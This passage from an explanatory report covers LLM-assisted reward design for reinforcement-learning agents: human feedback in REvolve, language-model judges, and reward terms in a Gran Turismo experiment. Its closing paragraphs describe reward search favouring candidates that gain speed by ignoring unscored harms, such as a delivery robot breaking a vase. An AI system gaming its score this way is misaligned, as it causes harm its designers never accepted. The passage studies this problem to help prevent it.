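Human feedback improved both methods on all three tasks. REvolve gained 46 to 72 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that people would prefer the agent trained with human feedback about 57% to 60% of the time. The advantage is modest, and the researchers ran each search only twice. BIRD's version of REvolve used benchmark scores instead of people, so its high ranking there doesn't show whether human feedback helps.

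People's feedback also covers only the situations they have watched. When Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's best driving reward to train new agents in heavier traffic, the agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Their results on the hand-written score were still close, at 0.68 for the agents and 0.75 for the human. The researchers suspect that the agents' vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case the reward may not have caused the failures.

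People can also supply information before training starts. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge outcomes directly, without any reward code. In one test, an agent had to decide whether to accept its share of a sum of money, and simulated users had different ideas of what was fair. The model judged accurately when given a single example with a short explanation, but its accuracy fell by about 32% on average without the explanation.

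### Requirements that the language model guesses

A language model can fill some gaps from its general knowledge. In the Gran Turismo experiment, all 200 rewards the researchers examined included terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving, which the instruction didn't mention. The closed loop started from the same instruction, so its rewards very likely had similar terms, yet only three of its ten final agents were valid. A reward can include the right term and still fail because the term's weight is wrong, as with the vase penalty of 1.

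The search can also discard a correct guess. Suppose nobody tells a language model about the vase on the delivery robot's short route, but it guesses that buildings contain fragile things and adds a penalty of 8 for breaking them. A robot trained with this penalty takes 6 steps to deliver its parcel, while a robot trained on another candidate without the penalty takes 4. If the search scores candidates by delivery time, it keeps the one without the penalty, and the robot breaks the vase.

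A wider search is more likely to find a candidate that gains speed by ignoring something the score leaves out. *Bird's-Eye View* predicts that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.
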